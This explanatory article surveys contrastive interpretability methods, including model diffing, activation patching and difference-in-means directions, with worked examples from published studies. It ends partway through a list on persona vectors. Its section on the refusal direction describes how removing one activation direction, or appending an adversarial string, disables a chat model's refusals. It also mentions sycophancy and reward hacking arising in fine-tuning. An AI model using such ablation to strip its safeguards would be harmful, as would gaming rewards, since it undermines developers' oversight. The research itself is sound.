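# Finding what matters inside neural networks by comparison

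## What a comparison holds fixed and what it shows

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network has learned by examining its internals as well as its outputs. Most of these networks are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They contain billions of numbers, adjusted little by little during training, and none of those numbers comes with a label. Researchers therefore often run a network on two texts that differ in one known way, or run two versions of the network on the same text, and look only at what differs inside. This follows the logic of a controlled experiment, but it doesn't show anything the two sides have in common.

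### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and scores every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, this unfinished sentence: "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right continuation is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers and Los Angeles is in California. Among capitals that fit in a single token, Sonnet's second choice was Albany.

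Sonnet, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps one long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes one layer's work in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

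h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, so "Bryant" can affect the list for "is". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately. The running list h is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. In the Bryant sentence, Sacramento's logit is higher than Albany's. A tool called the logit lens applies the same final matrix early, to an activation from a middle layer. One could use it to look for the layer at which Sacramento overtakes Albany. Barez and colleagues caution that middle layers may organise information differently from the last layer, which distorts the reading, and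 that a token that shows up in the reading may play no part in what the model does next.

Reading the raw list is hopeless, because a single number in it rarely stands for a single idea. The working hypothesis in the field is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern spread across the whole list, and that a network packs in far more such directions than the list has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover them. It rewrites an activation as a sum:

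activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each f is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, which pushes nearly all the strengths to zero on any given token. Each learned direction is called a latent or a feature. Researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

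To find the latents behind the answer "Sacramento", Templeton and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. The five with the largest effect were latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which roughly outline the steps from Bryant to Sacramento.

One can also increase a latent's value by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. When the same researchers set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

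A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), which produces the base model. A shorter round of training on selected material follows (fine-tuning), for instance to turn the base model into a chat assistant. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment during training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes. Such a model may give the token "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text, conceivably even at the end of a sentence about Kobe Bryant. "Cake" would still be much less likely there than "Sacramento", so nobody reading the output would notice the increase. Only a comparison with the base model's logits would reveal it.

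### The size of the search

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. About 65% were dead in the largest dictionary, which leaves nearly 12 million live ones. One person working nonstop would need about 22 years to look at each of these for a minute. Even then, the dictionary covers only one layer of one model and leaves part of the activation unexplained.

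Anyone can now run searches of this size using openly released dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes dictionaries for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, at three places within each layer, with up to a million latents per dictionary. The largest of these models has 62 layers, so one dictionary of 262,000 latents at each place in each layer comes to about 49 million latents.

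With open browsing, a researcher has no reason to look at one of these latents before another. Starting with the latents most active on the text of interest works badly for the Bryant sentence. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activity, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten that mattered most to the answer. The top of such a list often consists of latents for punctuation, syntax or particular words.

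Ranking by a difference did much better. Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributed to the gap between Sacramento's logit and Albany's, and eight of the ten highest-ranked latents were among the ten that mattered most. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents stayed at the top, while the California and Los Angeles latents, which have no bearing on the answer (Boston), had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. The ranking suggests which latents to examine first, but it can be a poor guide. On some other prompts it turned up latents for trivia questions in general, or latents that only echoed the input or the output.

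### The steps of a contrast

Contrasts vary widely in what they compare, but the procedure stays nearly the same. The steps below apply it to the cake model, which is the model under suspicion.

1. Choose a pair that differs in a known way. The natural partner for the cake model is the base model it came from.
2. Hold everything else fixed. Both models process the same text, token for token, and any internal readings come from the same layer. Kocher and colleagues use ordinary web text. Text that serves this purpose is the reference text.
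3. Subtract. For each possible next token at each position, take the fine-tuned model's logit minus the base model's logit. One can subtract activations or the strengths of latents in the same way.
4. Rank the differences. Kocher and colleagues note which tokens rose most at each position, then count how often each token appears among those risers across the whole text.
5. Read the top of the list. If it is full of words for cakes and ovens, the subject of the fine-tuning is no longer a mystery.
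6. Test by intervening. Steer with the direction that came out on top, or remove it, and see whether the behaviour follows.

Step 2 is harder than it looks because a subtraction captures every difference between the two sides, including those nobody had in mind. Kocher and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code. They grouped the differences by which tokens rose together, and the groups included one for baking and another for code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The fine-tuning did produce that change, but an auditor trying to learn what the model now believed would have had to recognise it as formatting and ignore it.

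Subtracting one list of numbers from another also requires each entry to mean the same thing in both lists. This is automatically true for two prompts in the same model. It is not true for models with different vocabularies, at least when comparing logits, and checkpoints far apart in training may encode the same concept along different directions.

Without step 6, the result is only a lead. Barez and colleagues imagine a latent for confessing to earlier faults that appears in a fine-tuned model and seems absent from the original. This difference does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, or that the original lacks any direction that could produce confessions. If steering along a direction reliably changes the behaviour, the direction has some causal influence. But steering may also disturb several other things, so a successful test does not explain how the model normally produces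 the behaviour.

### Three kinds of pair

Most of the work makes one of three comparisons. Comparing two prompts in one model shows which internal parts respond to the property that differs between the prompts. Comparing two models on the same text, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version, shows what the further training changed. Comparing two checkpoints from one training run shows when a capability or an internal structure appeared or disappeared.

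Pairs of prompts are the easiest to compare, since they need only one model. Some of Sonnet's latents respond strongly to almost any picture, so when Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, they discarded every latent that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining latent was the one for the bridge, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

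### Why fine-tuning should leave a short list

Comparing models assumes that the differences between them are easier to understand than a whole model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that this should hold for fine-tuning, because it typically uses far less computation than pretraining and aims at narrower changes. Kocher and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning mostly reweights or refocuses behaviour that the base model already had.

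There is some evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that fine-tuned models rely on mechanisms similar to those of their base models, and that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely carry over to the fine-tuned one. They also compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the two shared nearly all of a million latents. They conclude only that there is hope of finding a small set of changes in a mostly unchanged model.

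The hope is reasonable, but it does not follow from the compute figures alone. A small amount of training can still make many small changes, and the argument weakens as developers use more compute in the later stages. A method that looks for new parts is also poorly suited to finding existing parts that have been reweighted. Dumas, Minder and Nanda note that base models can probably show flattery and other troubling behaviours too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often these behaviours occur and what triggers them. In that case, the method has to find an existing latent that activates at a different strength or in a different setting.

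The assumption matters for safety because many behaviours that worry researchers arise during fine-tuning. These include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose).

### From software review to model diffing

When a colleague changes a program, programmers usually read the diff, a listing of the lines added or removed, rather than the whole program. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, the Clarity team at OpenAI, which included Chris Olah, Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Shan Carter, first proposed reviewing neural networks this way in 2018. Olah presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. That November, Evan Hubinger described the team's plans in a post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The Alignment Forum's page on *Model Diffing* traces the phrase "model diffing" to that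 post.

Researchers had compared networks for years before that, though usually to measure how alike two of them were. One method compares the distances that each network puts between the same data points; another, from 2017, computes correlations between two sets of activations. An auditor can learn from a similarity score that something has changed, but not what. In the post, Hubinger asked for differences in terms of "high-level concepts and abstractions", and already suggested following a single model through training in this way. The software analogy is loose here, because a programmer can read a changed line of code, whereas fine-tuning can shift nearly every number in a network slightly. A reader would learn nothing from a list of those shifts, so model diffing first needed readable units.

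Sparse autoencoders supplied candidates for such units. In October 2024 Lindsey and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, and their paper made the term "model diffing" popular. Its meaning has since narrowed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define it as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms, though the survey by Barez and colleagues still allows any two models. The practical aim has stayed close to the original. Dumas, Minder and Nanda open their post by asking whether OpenAI could have avoided releasing an absurdly sycophantic update, and suggest that model diffing, which nobody ran before the release, might have caught it.

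Work in 2026 has compared models using either their internal latents or their logits alone. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses latents, adapting the crosscoder to fine-tuning that changes only one narrow behaviour. Kocher and colleagues compare logits, as does *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026), which amplifies the difference between two models' logits while the fine-tuned model generates text. This recovers specific facts implanted by fine-tuning, whereas a leading method with full access to the activations gives only a vague description of their subject.

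## Pairs of prompts that differ in one thing

A researcher who runs one model on two prompts can subtract the activations, or can copy an activation from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes. The second method, activation patching, is a standard way to find which parts of a language model cause a particular answer. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

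### Three runs and one replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
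2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream of that point afresh.

If the model now answers Paris, the copied activation was enough to change the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for people outside the field, shows an example in which copying the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the answer from Rome to Paris. The logit lens had ranked France first and Paris third for that activation, so the patch revealed an effect that the lens's top result didn't.

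Each patched run tests one layer at one token position, so researchers repeat the third step for every combination and plot the results as a grid. A ten-token prompt in a 28-layer model requires 280 patched runs. The result for the last layer and last position is uninformative. The activation copied there determines the next token by itself, so the patch always restores the clean answer in full.

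Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching the whole residual stream first, then smaller parts, such as the output of one MLP or one attention head (each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel). A finer version, path patching, lets the copied activation reach only one later component. It can show whether a component affects the answer directly or through another component.

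The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that can generate corrupted prompts, filters out pairs whose lengths differ. It also logs a warning when both prompts have the same answer, since there is then no difference in answers to trace.

### Sufficient and necessary

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and show why with a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B.

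| Patch applied to A alone | C needs both A and B (AND) | C needs either A or B (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into the corrupted run | No change, because B is still corrupted | Restores the answer |
| Corrupted activation into the clean run | Breaks the answer | No change, because B is still clean |

A researcher who only restores clean activations would miss A and B in the AND arrangement, and one who only inserts corrupted activations would miss them in the OR arrangement, which is how redundant components behave.

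Restoring a component can also bring back the right answer without revealing the earlier steps that component depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not bring back "Prize" if "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words.

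### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that handle political leaders in general, because they behave the same way in both runs.

The field's most common test sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that produce this answer in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Some heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. A patch finds different heads depending on how the prompt is corrupted. The examples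 below come from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Names in the prompt | Right answer | What the pair traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Mary | (clean prompt) |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its place, since the answer is still the second name |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Both the name and its place |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |
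| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | Everything that depends on the names |

The choice of which names to change affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they found at most one of the three main name movers by patching. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, also uses two corrupted prompts. The clean prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple". One corrupted prompt replaces "apple" with "ada", and the other asks for the number of p's instead. Both change the right answer from one to two, but the first is used to trace information about the word and the second to trace information about the letter to count.

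Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to prompts during exploration, because such changes help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed set of components, they recommend using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the set is supposed to handle. The researcher then corrupts all the other components and checks that the behaviour persists.

### Scoring a patch

Most patches move the answer only part of the way, so researchers need a scale. The usual one starts from the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's:

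share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference between Paris and Rome is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and +1.5 after the patch. The patch restores (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 75% of the effect.

Measuring by probability gives a different figure for the same patch. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, the probability of Paris would be about 95% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 82% in the patched run, so the patch would restore 85% of the lost probability. A weaker patch that reached a logit difference of −1.5 would restore 25% by logits but only 15% by probability. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so its effect on the logits is roughly additive, but its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability.

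Measuring probability can also miss heads that make the right answer less likely, as Zhang and Nanda found with the John and Mary sentence. GPT-2 small has two such heads. In their corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of them lowered it by 0.022, which was below their cut-off for detection, so they missed that head. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference.

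The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise every name equally, but it can give a partial score to a patch that only damages the model. In the Paris example, a patch that broke the model and left both cities with equal logits would score (0 + 3) / 6 = 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately, although they trust the logit difference most when measures disagree.

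### From noise to replacement

Some early patching work used only one prompt. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual sentence by adding random noise to its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. They then restored MLP outputs several layers at a time and concluded that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of factual prompts, comparing noise with token replacement (Colosseum for Eiffel Tower). With noise, they saw a clear peak around layer 16. Across the settings they tried, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement. When they restored several layers together, the effect typically peaked at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects.

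Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reached in training. On clean John and Mary sentences, name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. After token replacement, they behaved the same way with the names swapped. After noise was added, they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Noise also made one early head that helps with the task appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable token exists, but they don't call the noise results illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

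Later work has mostly stopped using noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that generate mathematical formulas, uses averages and replacement tokens because noise and zeros both take activations outside their normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) replaces the tokens of an answer with their average and then restores clean activations one place at a time.

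Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that replacing a component's value with zero, an average or a value from another prompt is the same intervention at different doses. They measure the dose on a scale where +1 is the component's value on the original prompt, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt and 0 is the midpoint between those values. Zero or an average can fall anywhere on this scale, depending on the prompt. Results from these methods may therefore disagree simply because each method removed a different amount of the signal.

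### A gradient instead of thousands of runs

Exact patching needs one run per component per prompt, which soon becomes expensive for individual neurons or latents. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each activation:

estimated effect = gradient · (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The two ordinary runs give the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradient for every component. The ranking that picked out the Lakers and California latents in the Kobe Bryant example used a closely related estimate.

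The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the two activations, but often it isn't. If a later head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the activation barely affects the head, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the full activation might still redirect the head's attention completely.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of attribution patching's estimates on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so someone who tested only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

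They found that most of the error comes from the response of later layers rather than from the patched component itself. They correct it with a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes along the path. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting each one cut the error on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small from 18% to 3%. On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the error fell only from 61% to 57%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error on the John and Mary task from 22% to 47%, though using five steps brought it down to 18%.

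One can also run a few exact patches and use them to correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt the estimates for many components are off in the same direction. They measured a sample exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to check the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, and corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%.

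Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to predict the result of a patch. A model generally predicted the results of patches to its own activations better than another model did. All of these shortcuts still need exact patches, either as training data or as a final check on the components that matter.

### When other components compensate

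Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues disabled name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads partly replaced them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study of this "Hydra effect" in which later components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1 to the right answer's logit would lower that logit by only 0.3.

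Compensation also occurs when researchers disable many components together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair after researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL. Repair also appeared in Pythia-410M when the researchers kept the heads active but stored their weights at very low precision, so repair doesn't depend on removing heads.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that many of these components don't step in at all. They asked four models whether statements were true, found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the verdict, and varied the signal in those neurons. They then measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict. In most cases a straight line fitted the results:

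contribution = constant + γ × dose

For many components γ is negative, so in the normal model they reduce support for the verdict in proportion to the signal they receive. When a researcher removes the signal, the dose falls from 1 to 0 and the component's contribution rises by the size of γ. The contribution rises only because the component has stopped reducing that support, although it looks as though the component is compensating for the missing signal.

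A single deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it measures only one dose. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines on three doses and predicted two others, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 candidates, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the John and Mary task fitted the law, all with a negative γ. This is good evidence for one mechanism of self-repair, but the 81 candidates all wrote words for "true" or "false", so they are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. The line also holds only for doses within the normal range of activations.

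None of this recovers the missing effect from a single deletion. Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run helps when components are redundant, as in the OR arrangement, where either one is enough. Testing several intervention strengths shows whether a component switches on or only stops opposing the effect.

### Patching a single direction

Copying a whole activation transfers everything it encodes. A more selective patch copies only the activation's value along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The direction may come from averaging the differences in activations over many pairs of prompts, or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations.

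In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) used probes to study how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions, which require both picking an option and naming its letter. They made two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that moved the correct letter and one that moved the correct text. A probe could decode the position of the winning option right after the last option, but could decode the letter only near the end of the prompt, around "Answer: (".

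Patching along the probe's directions at the end of the options had a negligible effect on the answer, while patching along them at the opening bracket restored more than 100% of the effect. The activation at the end of the options evidently contains information about the winner, but along these directions it doesn't control the letter the model produces.

Wong and colleagues also patched the line break after each option, using a single direction that separates correct options from incorrect ones. The scores below are from prompts where the correct text had moved.

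| Share restored | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole activation | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options matched by letter | 75% | 18% | 38% | 91% |
| Options matched by text | −28% | 70% | 0% | 71% |

In Llama, with options matched by letter, patching one direction restored four times as much as patching the entire activation that contains it. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole activation contains other content that conflicts with the context it is patched into. Their explanation is plausible, but a one-direction patch can also succeed for a bad reason.

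Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose a network's activation has three entries. The first and third both equal the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second entry plus the third, so it equals the input and does not depend on the first entry.

- On a clean input of 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.
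- On a corrupted input of −1, the activation is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1.
- Patching along the direction that mixes the first two entries equally turns the corrupted activation into (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1.

The patch restores 100% of the effect without changing the third entry, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. It takes the difference from an entry that does not affect the output and writes half of it into an entry that is normally zero, which activates a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task and in factual recall. They check for the illusion by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation. In the toy network, this leaves only the second entry, which is zero in both runs, so the patch has no effect.

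Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition also rules out explanations most people would accept, and that the practical cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute doesn't change the arithmetic, so a high score still doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, as with steering. The dormant pathway remains a possible explanation for the Llama result, alongside the one Wong and colleagues prefer.

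### Prompts with and without an instruction

The one difference between two prompts can also be an instruction. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its probability of giving that word without the instruction was under 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

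Adding an instruction shifts the positions of later tokens, so Rana patched only the last position, where the answer begins. For 250 of the questions, Rana copied activations from the run without the instruction into the run with it. Patches in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. When the model had obeyed the instruction, the patch raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 in any layer up to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27.

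Layer 27 is the last layer, so 0.38 is the whole gap between the two runs. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative, because it shows that the last two layers can reapply most of the suppression, presumably by reading the instruction at earlier positions. Where the model had disobeyed, the patch lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so on average the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. This average partly reflects the choice of questions, because Rana drew equally from each probability range. Most failures in the full set came from the highest range, where the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

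Rana also tested a popular explanation, that the model disobeys because it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The model did so in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't distinguish the two. Looking only at the failures would have made the explanation seem right.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared runs with and without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a user's message. They tested 20 system prompts on 17 models and scored the similarity of each layer's activations between the two runs from 0 to 1. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assign a persona lowered the similarity below 0.95 in about half of the layers on average. Safety prompts did so in only 7% of layers, about the same as near-empty prompts. Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions hardly alter the model's computation,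 and that this helps explain why users can get around them.

They checked their measure with activation patching. In each model they replaced the activations of the five most changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, and did the same for the five least changed. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the most changed layers had the larger effect on the output. But by the study's own measure, the least changed layers had nearly the same activations in both runs, so replacing them could have had little effect. The test also used ten coding questions and scored how much of the output looked like code. Testing the claim about safety prompts would require patching runs that contain them and counting refusals.

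## Directions found by averaging two sets of prompts

Activation patching needs two prompts that line up token by token, and one pair usually differs in accidental ways as well as the intended one. Averaging over many prompts removes the need for alignment and cancels the accidents. A researcher writes one set of prompts that show a property and a second set that don't, records one activation per prompt at the same layer, and subtracts:

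direction = average activation on set A − average activation on set B

This difference-in-means direction needs no training. A researcher can steer the model with it, remove it from the model's activations, or measure how strongly it is present in them on a new prompt.

### When the sets differ in something else

Averaging cancels only the differences that vary at random, so any consistent difference between the two sets stays in the result, however many prompts there are. For example, to find a direction for formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. These requests also differ in medium, reader and probably the length of the reply.

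Suppose an activation had only two entries, the first rising with formality and the second with length.

| Set | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Formal emails | (2, 3) and (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Casual texts | (0, 1) and (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Difference | | (2, 3) |

The direction is 56 degrees from pure formality, so it is closer to length. Steering with it would lengthen the replies more than it made them formal. If the researcher added short formal notes and long casual letters until both sets averaged 2.5 on length, the difference would be (2, 0).

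The damage can be large. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built directions for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. The directions from the skewed examples had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The steering score fell from 0.57 out of 2 with the natural mix to 0.31 with the skewed examples. Subtracting the known topic direction brought it back to 0.58.

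Outside such an experiment, researchers don't know the topic direction. Xenos and colleagues therefore keep only the parts of a direction along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, which gave 0.54 without any topic labels. But this filter would not remove a confound that occurs only in the target's own examples, because it would look like part of the target.

Another check is to build the direction several times from different material. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) did this for 388 traits, each time subtracting the activations for a character rated low on the trait from those for a character rated high. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. A direction from one pair clearly reflects the trait, but it also reflects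 much that is specific to those two characters. Comparing one pair's direction with the average of four others raised the correlation to 0.75.

### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction behind these refusals in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other. Doing this at every layer, and at each of the few formatting tokens that follow the user's text, gave many candidate directions per model. They tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best caused refusals when added and prevented them when removed, while leaving the model's other behavior much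 as before.

The two interventions are simple. With r for the direction and r̂ for the same direction scaled to length 1:

adding: new h = h + r

removing: new h = h − (h · r̂) r̂

If r̂ were (1, 0), removing it would turn the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer but removed it at every layer, so that later layers could not reintroduce it.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe text. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

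They also used the refusal direction to measure the effect of certain strings of odd characters that get a model to comply when appended to a harmful request. They tested only one such string, on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. It lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen on harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

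Models also decline requests that are incomplete or impossible for them, or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions typically had similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

They then removed single directions and counted how many harmful prompts each model stopped refusing.

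| Source of the removed direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Requests for help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Only the direction from the mixture worked well in all three models. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from four datasets, which may help explain why their direction worked so broadly. The 1.8% figure in the first row needs caution, because it is hard to reconcile with another result that Joad and colleagues report. When they removed the general safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but refusals of incomplete or impossible requests persisted at 30% to 50%.

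Adding the directions gave a more uniform result. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all of them act as one shared control for whether the model refuses. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because refusal rates can't differ much when every direction makes the model refuse almost everything. The direction from incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where it left both rates at about 50%, their starting level.

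The directions did produce differently worded refusals. Steering with the one from requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while steering with the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues extended the method to character traits in 2025 under the name persona vectors, with traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The researcher supplies a description of the trait, and a language model writes most of the rest. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows their recipe, sets it out for seven traits:

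1. Write five versions of an instruction to show the trait and five of an instruction to show its opposite.
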